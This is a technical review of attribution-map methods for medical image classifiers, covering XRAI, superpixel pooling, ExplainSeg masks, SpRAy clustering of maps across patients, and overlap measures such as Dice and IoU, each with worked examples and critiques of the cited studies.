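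These results are good evidence that the classifier is useful, but they don't show whether the circles affected the GPs' decisions. Along with the circles, the GPs received the proposal, a score, an enhanced photograph and a sortable list of patients, and accepting a proposal automatically generated the clinical report. Any of these could have changed their decisions. The circles can't explain why the GPs accepted nearly all the proposals not to refer, since those photographs had none. Proposals to refer because of poor image quality didn't need circles either, so even the first column of percentages mixes cases with and without them.

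The study also had no control group, as the developers acknowledge. The proportion of unreadable photographs rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, then fell to 7% in 2023, which could have affected referrals. A change in which GP read the photographs could also have had an effect. At the rates in the table, moving a tenth of all sessions from GP 1 to GP 3 would raise the overall examination rate by about one percentage point, compared with the observed rise of 1.6 points.

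The developers illustrate the circles with one example, which shows a photograph, its attribution map and the resulting annotations. They say the circles "usually highlight DR signs such as hemorrhages", but do not report how many circles contained a lesion or how many lesions had no circle. Their reference set of 489 eyes couldn't provide these figures or a measure of overlap, because the three ophthalmologists labelled each eye as a whole and did not mark lesions.

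Testing whether the circles help doctors would take a different experiment. The hospital could show circles for a random half of the positive predictions and keep the proposal, score and enhanced photograph the same in both halves. An ophthalmologist who didn't know which patients had circles would then judge the GPs' decisions. A third group with circles of the same size in random places would show whether the GPs respond to the location of the circles or just to their presence.

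## Grouping pixels by regions of the image

Density-based clustering uses only the positions of the highlighted pixels, so a cluster can include half of a haemorrhage and a strip of healthy tissue beside it. Region-based methods also use the colours and edges of the photograph. Many first divide the image into superpixels (small connected patches of similar pixels) and then combine the attributions inside each patch. The resulting outlines are clean, but they come from the photograph rather than the classifier.

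### XRAI

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, built the best-known of these methods on top of integrated gradients. It works as follows:

1. Cut the photograph into segments six times, from fine to coarse, with an algorithm that joins similar neighbouring pixels. Ignore segments smaller than 20 pixels.
2. Widen each segment by 5 pixels, because attributions on the two sides of a thin edge are often related.
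3. Compute integrated gradients with a black and a white baseline and combine the two maps.
4. For each segment, add up the attributions of the pixels that are not yet in the mask and divide by the number of those pixels. This is the segment's gain.
5. Add the segment with the highest gain to the mask, recalculate the other gains, and repeat until the mask covers the image or no segments are left.

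Segments are ranked by the order in which they enter the mask. Segmenting the image six times makes this ranking less dependent on any one setting of the segmentation algorithm.

Suppose a retinal photograph has three candidate segments: a haemorrhage, a larger segment containing that haemorrhage and the surrounding tissue, and a piece of blood vessel.

| Segment | Pixels | Sum of attributions | Gain per 1,000 pixels at the start | Gain once the haemorrhage is in the mask |
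|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 40 | 0.60 | 15.0 | – |
| Haemorrhage and surrounding tissue | 200 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Vessel | 300 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The haemorrhage enters the mask first. The surrounding tissue adds only 0.10 over 160 new pixels, so the vessel comes second. Kapishnikov and colleagues used a variant for their published results, in which the gain is the average over the whole mask, including the new segment. That average is 3.5 with the surrounding tissue and 2.6 with the vessel, so the surrounding tissue would come second. They note that the version in the table can give better results.

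The pair of baselines is meant to give dark and bright pixels an equal chance of receiving attribution, since a pixel's distances from black and white always add up to 1. But for a pixel of value x, integrated gradients multiplies by the signed differences x and x − 1, which add up to 2x − 1, or zero if the pixel is mid-grey. In the earlier haemorrhage example, the attributions were −0.2 with a black baseline and +1.8 with a white one. Their average is +0.8, the same as the attribution with a mid-grey baseline. Where the output depends roughly linearly on a pixel, two baselines therefore give mid-grey pixels little or no attribution, just as a single grey baseline does.

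### How well XRAI performed

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the rankings on ImageNet photographs. They blurred each photograph, restored it region by region in order of importance, and recorded how fast the class probability recovered. They plotted the recovery against the image's compressed file size rather than the number of sharp pixels, because counting pixels would penalise connected regions. They separately measured how well the maps matched the objects' outlines. Higher values are better in every column.

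| Method | Recovery, ResNet50 | Recovery, Inception | Match with object outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.836 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.742 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.729 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.710 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.403 | – |

XRAI clearly beat integrated gradients in both tests, but it clearly beat Grad-CAM only in matching outlines. A method that starts from segments of the photograph has an advantage in that test whatever the classifier does, so the lead over Grad-CAM reflects the segmentation more than the attributions.

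These are photographs of birds, dogs and balloons. Google Cloud sells a service that offers both methods. Its documentation, *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, warns that XRAI does not work well on low-contrast images of a single shade, such as X-rays, and recommends plain integrated gradients for them. A retinal photograph has more contrast than an X-ray, but much of it is also one shade.

Small lesions are a further difficulty. A microaneurysm of a few pixels falls below the 20-pixel minimum, so it can appear only as part of a larger segment. A lesion of 5 by 5 pixels meets the minimum, but widening it by 5 pixels on every side makes the segment about 15 by 15. If the added tissue has no attribution, the gain falls to a ninth. Enlarging the photograph before segmentation would help but take longer. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues measured about 31 seconds per image for XRAI in *SWAG*,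 on images of only 224 by 224 pixels.

*Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI maps to show why a network expected people to tap on a given part of a phone screen. Its user evaluation found that the maps take practice to read, because a highlighted region influences the prediction but is not necessarily tappable itself. According to the study, XRAI values also cannot be compared between images.

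### Averaging within superpixels

A simpler method keeps one fixed set of superpixels and replaces each pixel's value with the average of its superpixel. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, proposed this to reduce the differences between training runs. They compare a network's gradient map with the map of an ideal network trained on unlimited data. Call the difference at pixel i its error e_i. For a superpixel S with |S| pixels, the squared errors add up to

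Σ e_i² = |S| × (average error)² + |S| × (variance of the errors within S)

Averaging removes the second term and leaves the first. If two pixels have errors of 0.3 and −0.1, their squares add up to 0.10. After averaging, both errors are 0.1 and the squares add up to 0.02. If the errors of 100 pixels were independent, their average would have a typical error one tenth that of a single pixel. Averaging does not reduce an error shared by the whole superpixel.

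The proof compares the averaged map with an averaged version of the ideal map, so detail lost in averaging does not count as an error. This is a limitation for small lesions. A four-pixel haemorrhage in a 400-pixel superpixel would fade to a hundredth of its strength, and this loss would not add to the calculated error. The proof also holds for any way of dividing up the pixels, including a random one, so experiments are needed to show whether superpixels are a good choice.

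To measure stability, Gong and colleagues compared maps of the same pictures from two separately trained networks. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny everyday pictures, they trained the networks on separate parts of the data. For ImageNet, they used two pretrained copies of EfficientNet-B0 from different software packages. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images. The pixel maps had low similarity for almost every attribution method, and averaging within superpixels raised it considerably. The averaged maps were also more similar to each other than XRAI's maps were, probably because XRAI's regions depend on the attributions and so can differ between networks.

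Part of this increase would occur whatever the networks learned, because both maps use the same superpixels and so have the same boundaries. In a window inside one superpixel, both maps are flat, so the part of SSIM that measures contrast and pattern equals 1, its maximum. Two maps of random numbers would also become more similar, and comparing their increase with this one would show how much of it comes from the networks.

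Tests of whether the maps still identify influential pixels are more informative. Gong and colleagues deleted or inserted the pixels of 200 ImageNet photographs in order of importance and tracked the class probability. They grouped the pixels into superpixels, squares or random groups, with the same number of groups each time. The table gives their results for integrated gradients.

| Grouping | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
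|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 60.5% |
| Superpixels | 13.4% | 64.4% |
| Squares | 18.5% | 61.8% |
| Random groups | 21.2% | 49.3% |

Superpixels beat the other groupings in both the insertion and deletion tests, so following the image's edges preserves information about the classifier. Superpixels also did better than single pixels on insertion, where restoring a recognisable patch helps to bring back the prediction. They did worse than single pixels on deletion, where removing a few precisely chosen pixels can disrupt it.

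Dividing each ImageNet photograph into 1,000 to 2,000 groups worked best. In a retinal photograph of 672 by 672 pixels, groups would then average 226 to 452 pixels each, far larger than a microaneurysm. A developer would need many more groups, and each would reduce noise less.

Averaging within superpixels, like averaging over several networks, is better suited to researching a disease than to debugging a particular model. Gong and colleagues say that instability between networks may matter less for debugging.

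### ExplainSeg

Some developers go further and turn the attribution map into a mask, a yes-or-no label for every pixel. Ma, Stathaki and Lazarou (2025), in *No Masks Needed*, wanted to outline lesions without the pixel-by-pixel markings that doctors would otherwise have to draw. Their method, ExplainSeg, trains a classifier on image labels and derives the outline from its explanation:

1. Take a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, pretrained on everyday images. Add a classification layer and train it on the medical images, leaving most of the network unchanged.
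2. Compute integrated gradients for five noisy copies of the image with Captum's Noise Tunnel and average the maps.
3. Optionally, multiply the result by a feature map from inside the network to suppress stray pixels.
4. Convert the map into a rough mask, with either morphology or normalised cut.
5. Refine the edges of the mask using the original image.

Averaging five copies would reduce the noise by a factor of only 2.2 if their errors were independent, so the later steps still have to remove much of it.

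**Otsu thresholding** is the simplest way to make a mask. It tries every threshold and keeps the one that minimises the variance within the two resulting groups. For attributions of 1, 1, 2, 8 and 9, it separates the first three from the last two. It has the same goal as k-means with two groups, and there are no parameters to set.

Otsu's method works badly when the lesion is tiny. Suppose 9,990 background pixels have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ten lesion pixels have a value of 3. Separating the lesion from the background leaves a total squared deviation of about 830 within the two groups. Splitting at 0.5 instead leaves only about 260, so the method would select roughly 5,000 background pixels along with the ten lesion pixels. It also finds a threshold in a map of pure noise.

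**Morphology** means operations on the shapes in a mask. Ma and colleagues first equalise the histogram of the map, which spreads its values evenly over the available range. They apply a threshold, label the connected components and remove artefacts at the border. They then grow the regions (dilation) to join fragments, shrink them again (erosion) to tidy their outlines, and fill small holes. Starting with equalisation is risky because, if it worked perfectly and Otsu's method then chose the threshold, half of the pixels would pass whatever the map looked like.

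**Normalised cut** treats the pixels as points in a network of links. The weight w_ij of a link is the similarity of pixels i and j, which ExplainSeg takes from the attribution map. The algorithm divides all the pixels V into two sets, A and B, so as to minimise

NCut(A, B) = Cut(A, B)/Assoc(A, V) + Cut(A, B)/Assoc(B, V)

Cut(A, B) is the total weight of the links between the two sets. Assoc(A, V) is the total weight of the links from pixels in A to all pixels.

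Dividing by Assoc prevents the algorithm from simply cutting off a stray pixel. For example, five pixels in a row might have successive links with weights of 1, 0.2, 1 and 0.1. The weakest link leads to the fifth pixel, so the smallest plain cut would separate that pixel from the rest. But that cut has a normalised value of 0.1/0.1 + 0.1/4.5 = 1.02. Cutting between the second and third pixels gives 0.2/2.2 + 0.2/2.4 = 0.17, so normalised cut divides the row there. The fifth pixel stays in a region with the third and fourth, whereas DBSCAN might have discarded it as noise.

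Checking every possible division would take far too long, so software writes the links as a matrix, computes one of its eigenvectors and assigns each pixel to a side according to its entry in that vector. This is a form of spectral clustering. *Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023) applies spectral clustering or k-means to a network's internal feature maps, and *CF-CAM* (He, Pan and Yao, 2025) applies DBSCAN to a network's internal channels. Both methods group these internal outputs, not the pixels of an integrated gradients map, and then build a coarse heatmap like Grad-CAM's.

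The photograph itself enters ExplainSeg in the last step, through a dense conditional random field. This model gives each possible mask an energy:

E = Σ u_i + Σ p_ij

The penalty u_i is high if pixel i's label disagrees with the rough mask. The penalty p_ij is high if pixels i and j have different labels even though they are close together and similar in colour. A mask with low total energy stays close to the rough mask but moves its boundary to the nearest visible edge.

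### What the ablation found

Ma and colleagues tested the four combinations of map and processing on three collections: microscope images of cell nuclei, mammograms, and colonoscopy images of polyps. They compared the masks with expert markings using the Dice score, which is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas, expressed as a percentage. A perfect match scores 100.

| Map | Processing | Nuclei | Mammograms | Polyps |
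|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Morphology | 16.0 | 34.3 | 44.6 |
| Integrated gradients | Normalised cut | 20.6 | 43.7 | 41.4 |
| Multiplied by feature map | Morphology | 22.4 | 32.3 | 45.6 |
| Multiplied by feature map | Normalised cut | 20.1 | 25.6 | 45.9 |

With the plain map, normalised cut did better than morphology on mammograms and nuclei but worse on polyps. Multiplying the map by the feature map improved results on polyps but made normalised cut much worse on mammograms. The best combination differed in each collection, so a developer with a new kind of image needs some expert masks to choose one, even though the method was supposed to make those masks unnecessary.

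Even the best scores are low for a mask that a doctor might rely on. If the predicted and marked areas were the same size, a Dice score of 43.7 would mean that less than half of each overlapped the other.

The scores may also be too high, because Ma and colleagues evaluated the masks on the training images together with the validation images. The training images made up 1,276 of the 1,510 mammograms (85%) and 600 of the 665 nuclei images. The researchers justify including them by saying that training used no expert masks. But a classifier can still behave differently on images it has trained on, and separate scores for the validation images would have shown whether this raised the results. The justification also fails for the polyp images, because training did use their expert masks. Every image in that collection contains a polyp, so they cut the images into patches and used the masks to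 label each patch as containing polyp pixels or not, which gave the classifier coarse information about where the polyps were.

Comparisons with other methods favour ExplainSeg on two of the three collections. With the plain map and normalised cut, ExplainSeg scored 43.7 on mammograms and 20.6 on nuclei, while MaskCut, which outlines objects without labels, scored 8.5 and 14.3. On polyps, MaskCut scored higher, with 48.4 to ExplainSeg's 41.4. Ma and colleagues suggest that colonoscopy images resemble the ordinary photographs used to train MaskCut's network. The edges and textures of an image can therefore be enough to outline a polyp without a polyp classifier.

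Their ablation has no version without the final edge refinement, so it is unclear how much of any score comes from the classifier's attributions and how much from the image's edges.

### Edges that come from the photograph

The main objection to region-based maps is that the segmentation algorithm makes the outline of a segment follow the anatomy, even if the classifier's evidence does not follow it.

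Suppose a faint speck of dust lies over the optic disc in a retinal photograph. The speck covers 20 pixels and has an attribution of 0.5, and the rest of the disc has none. A pixel map would show a bright speck. If the segmentation treats the disc as one region of 2,000 pixels, however, an averaged map will colour the whole disc lightly and evenly. A doctor would then draw the plausible but wrong conclusion that the classifier uses the optic disc.

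A segment's boundary can even determine the sign of its total attribution. In the earlier example of a classifier that compares a lesion with its surroundings, integrated gradients with a black baseline assigned −0.1 to the lesion and +0.6 to the surrounding tissue. The total is −0.1 if the segment contains only the lesion, but +0.5 if it also includes the surrounding tissue.

Kapishnikov and colleagues use completeness to argue that attributions summed over regions are more stable than single-pixel attributions, which can be unreliable. They constructed two-pixel functions in which both pixels are equally important near the image. Integrated gradients sometimes assigned zero attribution to one of them, because the attributions also depend on how the function behaves far from the image, but the sum of the two was unaffected. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, attributions for "cat" had mixed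 signs everywhere, but their sum was positive over the cat and negative over the dog.

The reply is correct about totals. Pooling preserves the total attribution under these conditions:

- Every pixel belongs to exactly one region. XRAI's six segmentations overlap, so adding up all the segments would count most pixels about six times.
- The software adds signed attributions, without first clipping them, rescaling them or dropping negative values.
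- Pooling comes after the multiplication by x − x′. Take two pixels with gradients of 1 and −1 that differ from the baseline by 1 and 0.2. Their attributions add up to 0.8, but averaging the gradients first gives zero.
- The report includes the regions that the display leaves out.

ExplainSeg's masks don't meet these conditions because they only label each pixel yes or no and don't show how much attribution it has. XRAI's ranking doesn't show amounts either, but a developer can print each region's total attribution alongside it.

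Completeness guarantees the total attribution over the image, but not that the total is divided correctly among regions or pixels. The two-pixel test treated the entire image as one region, so completeness guaranteed that region's sum. If the two pixels in the earlier example of min(x1, x2) were two lesions, the first would still get the entire output after pooling. A region's sum also isn't the amount by which that region raises the output on its own, because adding only the first pixel to a blank image would leave the output at min(1, 0) = 0.

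### Regions taken from the network

Another answer to the objection is to draw the regions from what the network computes. Hartley and colleagues built superpixels from the photograph, from the photograph and gradients together, and from gradients alone. They then deleted regions in order of importance. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, superpixels from the photograph scored 0.119, those from gradients alone scored 0.095, and XRAI scored 0.137, where lower is better. Gradient-based superpixels beat photograph-based ones for both networks on all four image collections.

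The advantage disappeared in a stricter test on photographs of birds and dogs, in which the researchers retrained the network after each round of deletions. Superpixels from gradients alone then did slightly worse than those from the photograph. The gradients came from guided backpropagation, whose maps barely change when a network's upper layers are randomized, so the new regions may still partly follow the image's edges. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* takes its regions from the classifier's internal activations instead.

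A developer who is free to design the classifier can avoid the mismatch. *A Region-Based Approach to Diabetic Retinopathy Classification with Superpixel Tokenization* describes a network that takes superpixels as input, starting from 256, 1,024 or 4,096 per photograph. The regions on the map are then the units that the classifier worked with, although a region's colour still doesn't show which pixels inside it mattered.

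A developer with an existing classifier can use three checks to see how much of a neat map comes from the photograph. The first is to shuffle the pixel attributions at random and run the same grouping again. If the result still looks anatomical, its outlines are no evidence about the classifier. The second is to replace the superpixels with squares of similar size and see whether the same areas stand out. The third is to calculate how much of each region's attribution lies in its strongest 5% of pixels. For the optic disc with the speck of dust, that share would be 100%, and the developer would know to look at the pixel map before naming the structure.

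## Clustering attribution maps across patients

Clustering can also group patients by their whole attribution maps. Each map is one point, and similar maps form a cluster. The aim is to learn which kinds of evidence a classifier responds to, and in which patients.

Averaging over all patients is simpler than clustering but can mislead. Gryshchuk and colleagues averaged the maps for each form of dementia. If their classifier had responded to the left hippocampus in half of the Alzheimer's patients and to the right one in the other half, the average would show both sides at half strength, a pattern found in no patient. Clustering first would separate the two groups. Averaging within each cluster then removes much of the noise that differs between patients, but errors common to all the maps remain.

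### The procedure

1. Compute one map per patient, for the same output and with the same baseline, and treat each diagnosis separately.
2. Align the maps so that a given position means the same anatomy in every patient, or turn each map into numbers that don't depend on position.
3. Reduce the number of dimensions, for instance by adding up the attributions in each square of a coarse grid.
4. Choose a distance between maps.
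5. Cluster the maps.
6. Choose the number of clusters.
7. Inspect the members of each cluster: their images, their original maps and their records, including camera and hospital.

Pooling in step 3 suppresses noise before clustering but, like averaging within superpixels, dilutes small lesions. In a 672 by 672 pixel retinal photograph, each square of a 20 by 20 grid contains about 1,130 pixels, so a four-pixel microaneurysm can easily disappear.

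The distance in step 4 determines which maps count as similar. Suppose each map has two squares, and three patients have the values (4, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second patient's map is closer in Euclidean distance to the third's (1.4) than to the first's (3), although the first two maps highlight the same place. Scaling every map to the same length fixes this. But it enlarges maps that contain almost nothing, so the clustering should exclude patients whose output barely differs from the baseline's.

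### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced this procedure as spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. The researchers wanted to find classifiers that succeed in a similar way, without having to look through thousands of heatmaps.

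They pooled each map to 20 by 20 values and linked it to the k maps most similar to it, with k equal to the logarithm of the number of maps. The links form a matrix W, with w_ij = 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. If D is the diagonal matrix containing each map's number of links, the graph Laplacian is

L = D − W

The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few stray links, which turn some of the zeros into small positive numbers. One therefore sorts the eigenvalues and looks for the first large jump, the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before it is the suggested number of clusters. Six maps are enough to show this:

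| Links | Eigenvalues | Suggested clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of three, fully linked inside | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 |
| The same, with one link between the groups | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | 2 |
| All six linked to each other | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 |

An ordinary algorithm such as k-means then assigns the maps to clusters, using the eigenvectors as coordinates. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L but interpreted the gap the same way.

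They tried the method on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. An older classifier, based on statistics of small image patches, recognised horses almost as well as a neural network (average precision of 80% versus 82%). The eigenvalues for its horse maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth, and the analysis produced four clusters. One contained horses with riders, and another hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two contained a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. For the neural network, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single cluster.

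The tag probably formed two clusters, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, because resizing them to the same grid made the tag look different in each group. One shortcut can therefore appear as two strategies if the maps are poorly aligned.

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited photographs to test whether the classifier used the tag, since the clusters alone did not prove it. The classifier no longer classified a horse photograph as "horse" after they removed the tag, and its output for a car photograph changed to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it.

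The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting maps by hand, so a second finding is better evidence for the method. Among the neural network's maps for aeroplanes, a small cluster highlighted the top and bottom borders of the image, a pattern the researchers had missed when inspecting maps by hand. The software had padded the photographs to a square by repeating their edge pixels, which for aeroplanes were mostly plain sky. Replacing this padding with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other padding they tried.

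*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the analysis with scores for how well each cluster separates from the rest, so a developer can inspect the most suspicious classes and clusters first.

### Using integrated gradients instead

Lapuschkin and colleagues computed their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output and divides each neuron's share of it among that neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions. The clustering needs only the finished maps, so integrated gradients can replace LRP. Delzer and Bender (2026) also note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that any attribution method could in theory supply the maps.

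With a black baseline, integrated gradients attributions scale with brightness, so photographs from two cameras with different exposures can form separate clusters even if the classifier treats them alike. A second baseline would help reveal this problem.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy independently, using a variant of LRP. They trained classifiers on images with a known shortcut and checked whether clustering could find the few images in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong class. The table shows one group of these images from each of four image collections.

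| Images | Shortcut | True size of the group | Images assigned to it | Correctly assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares | Background brightness | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Faces | Opacity of a watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Lymph node tissue with cancer | Colour tint of the hospital's slides | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Growing ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 114 | 145 | 92 |

These figures overstate how well the method works. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could reproduce the results.

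Clustering attribution maps can miss the shortcut a classifier relies on if an odd but rare artefact determines the clusters instead, as happened with the lymph node images from healthy tissue. The classifier was right on 99% of the validation images, which had the same link between hospital and diagnosis as the training images, but on only 55% of a balanced test set, so it had clearly learned the tint. Yet clustering grouped the maps of healthy tissue by a black bar that covered part of a few images, and did not reveal the tint.

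Delzer and Bender found that clear heatmaps did not guarantee good clusters and that poor-looking ones sometimes clustered very well. They conclude that good clustering requires patterns that are consistent within a group and differ between groups. Cleaning each map before clustering is therefore not always necessary, and thresholding could remove a faint pattern that many patients share.

### Explanation-weighted clustering

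A method for medical images where findings have no fixed place comes from Thunold, Riegler and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Diagnostic Framework Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Clustering*. They worked with images from inside the digestive tract and clustered the images themselves, after fading out whatever the classifier had not used:

1. Compute a map for each image that the classifier labels as diseased.
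2. Apply a smoothing function, which pushes weak values towards zero and amplifies strong ones. One setting determines where the change occurs and the other how abrupt it is.
3. Set negative values to zero and multiply the image by the map, pixel by pixel.
4. Run the product through a ResNet50 network and keep the 256 numbers it computes just before its classification layer.
5. Reduce these numbers further with singular value decomposition, and cluster them with k-means.

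Thunold and colleagues made the maps with occlusion rather than integrated gradients, and they report that occlusion did better than gradient-based methods in their experiments. The software slides a grey square over the image, and each pixel's importance is the average change in the predicted probability over all the positions where the square covered it. They chose the smoothing function's settings by eye.

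The test collections used real images with coloured shapes added to some of them, so the correct clusters were known in advance. The first collection contained 10,000 healthy images and a "diseased" copy of each, with either a yellow rectangle or a blue ellipse added. In the second, half of the diseased images showed real polyps and the other half a blue ellipse. The classifier was trained only on the labels "healthy" and "diseased", so the clustering had to find the two kinds of disease.

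The clustering was scored with the Rand index, the share of image pairs correctly placed together or apart. In the first collection, the index was at or near 1. In the second, it was 0.92 with a network trained only on everyday photographs and 1 with the network trained to make the diagnosis. For two clusters of equal size, 0.92 means that about 4% of the images are in the wrong cluster.

This test was easy because the shapes were 20% to 25% as wide and as high as the image and differed strongly in colour from each other and from a polyp. Separating two similar-looking types of polyp would be a better test of clinical usefulness. Thunold and colleagues also say that unweighted images grouped by unrelated features, but they did not publish that comparison.

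Multiplying importance by pixel brightness would make dark lesions hard to see in retinal photographs. If a haemorrhage has a brightness of 0.1, an exudate has 0.9 and both are equally important, the haemorrhage is nine times fainter in the product and almost merges with the blacked-out background. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would make this worse because they already include a brightness factor, so the multiplication would apply it twice.

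### Alignment: brains and retinas

Comparing maps position by position works best for brain scans, because software can warp every scan to a standard template so that a given voxel lies in roughly the same structure in every patient.

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, applied SpRAy to LRP maps of MRI scans that reflect iron in the brain. They compared three networks. The first used the whole head and was 64% accurate. The second used scans with everything outside the brain removed and was 77% accurate. The third also used the whole head, but its training rewarded relevance inside the brain, and it was 76% accurate.

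Only the last network's maps grouped by diagnosis, and only after warping. One cluster contained only Alzheimer's patients and had more relevance in the right basal ganglia, deep brain structures where iron often builds up in this disease. Another contained mostly healthy people, and a third was mixed. The most accurate network's clusters seemed to depend on the brain's outline and volume. Warping merged these clusters, and Tinauer and colleagues warn that it may hide features tied to position. It is therefore worth clustering the maps before warping to look for effects of position and preprocessing, and again afterward to look for anatomical patterns.

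The 226 Alzheimer's scans came from only 117 patients. Two scans of one person are likely to have similar maps, so including both can create links unrelated to the disease. The procedure above therefore uses one map per patient.

Alignment can also introduce patterns into the maps. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that the difference between the maps of autistic people and controls formed a rim along the surface of the brain, and acknowledges that this may partly reflect skull removal or alignment. The rim appeared in all three viewing directions, which rules out a fault in a single slice, but a preprocessing error could still explain it because it would affect the whole volume.

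Retinal lesions can be anywhere, so clustering maps by position would separate two photographs with identical haemorrhages in opposite corners, because their maps don't overlap. It could also group a haemorrhage with an exudate in the same place, because their maps can be nearly identical. Left and right eyes are mirror images, so a classifier that responds to the optic disc would produce one cluster for each side unless the software flips the images from one side. Endoscopic images are even harder to cluster by position because the camera moves and turns.

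Camera artefacts, by contrast, stay in one place. The dust spots that Biswas and colleagues noticed in photographs from one clinic are the sort of pattern that unaligned clustering detects well. Detecting such artefacts may be its best use for retinal photographs.

Grouping lesions by type requires features that don't depend on where the lesion is in the image. One way to get them is to attribute the output to the channels of a late layer and add up each channel's attributions over the whole image. *Explaining Digital Pathology Models via Clustering Activations* (2025) instead clusters a network's internal activations and colours each of the six resulting patterns on the slide. A pathologist could describe the patterns, but two largely overlapped with others. One pattern, of densely packed nuclei, identified a kind of tissue rather than a diagnosis, because it corresponded to cancer in slides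 with tumours and to normal tissue in slides without them.

### How many clusters, and clusters of what

The eigengap is clear only when the groups are. The silhouette coefficient, which Thunold and colleagues used, can never suggest a single cluster.

Stability under resampling is another useful check, but it doesn't show that the clusters reflect medical differences. *Multi-scale radiomics in pelvic MRI for endometriosis subtyping* (2026) clustered measurements from scans rather than attribution maps. Dividing the data into two clusters scored best, with silhouette values of only 0.24 to 0.37, yet k-means found similar clusters in resampled data (an adjusted Rand index of 0.70 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study attributes the clusters to differences in how the scans were acquired rather than to subtypes of the disease.

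Clusters within one diagnosis can reflect real subgroups. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which a single class contained two subgroups. Clustering the attributions from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, recovered both, and the attributions of three different classifiers agreed on them. But each input in the simulation had a fixed meaning, unlike a pixel in a retinal photograph.

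Even pure noise produces clusters with different averages. If each patient has one normally distributed random number with a mean of zero, splitting the patients at zero gives two groups that average about 0.8 standard deviations above and below it. To avoid being misled by this, a developer can use two scans of each patient, forming the clusters from the maps of the first scans and then averaging the maps of the second scans within each cluster. Differences due to chance should disappear in these averages.

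To find out whether a cluster reflects a camera or hospital, the developer can compare the records of patients in the cluster with those of all patients who have the same diagnosis. *NormMoX* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to brain measurements from autistic people and controls, suggests a stricter test. It shuffles the diagnoses within each site and checks how much attribution remains. Shuffling breaks the link between brain and diagnosis but keeps the share of patients at each site. If a network retrained on the shuffled labels still produces the same cluster of maps, the cluster is not evidence of disease.

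### What a cluster can establish

A stable cluster means that a pattern of attributions recurs in a group of patients. It suggests how the classifier works, and changing the suspected feature in the images, as with the source tag, can confirm this. The lack of a suspicious cluster is much weaker evidence. A shortcut present in every image of a diagnosis would give all the maps the same pattern, so no separate group would form. Very small groups can also go unnoticed. With 500 maps, the rule of Lapuschkin and colleagues links each map to about six others, so a group of fewer than seven always has links to maps outside it.

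Assigning a patient's map to a cluster leaves its attributions unchanged, so clustering across patients doesn't clean individual maps. The cluster's average map would look cleaner, but most of it would come from other patients' images. If 49 maps highlight only the hippocampus and the fiftieth also highlights a small bleed elsewhere, the bleed appears in the average at a fiftieth of its strength. The average map's attributions also add up to the mean change in output for all 50 patients, so they can't account for the score of the patient the doctor is treating.

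## Checking highlighted regions against clinical findings

Developers measure clinical agreement by comparing an attribution map, cleaned or not, with the lesions an expert outlined on the same image. The result depends as much on the measure, the threshold and the size of the lesions as on the attribution method.

### Measures of overlap

Suppose the software highlights 400 pixels of a retinal photograph, an ophthalmologist has outlined a haemorrhage of 300 pixels, and the two areas share 150 pixels.

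| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 150 / 400 | 0.375 |
| Recall | 150 / 300 | 0.50 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 150 / (400 + 300 − 150) | 0.27 |
| Dice | 2 × 150 / (400 + 300) | 0.43 |

Precision is the share of the highlighted pixels that lie inside the lesion, and recall is the share of the lesion that the software highlighted. Highlighting the whole photograph would bring recall to 1 and precision close to zero, so a report needs both. IoU and Dice each combine precision and recall into one number. On a single image they rank two maps in the same order, because Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), but the Dice score is usually higher. ExplainSeg's best Dice score for mammograms, 0.437, would correspond to an IoU of 0.28.

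The pointing game uses only the strongest pixel of the map. If that pixel is inside the lesion, the image counts as a hit, and the score is the share of images with a hit. The map in the example could be a hit or a miss, since the other 399 highlighted pixels don't affect the result. This metric suits a user who wants to know whether the map draws the eye to the right place first.

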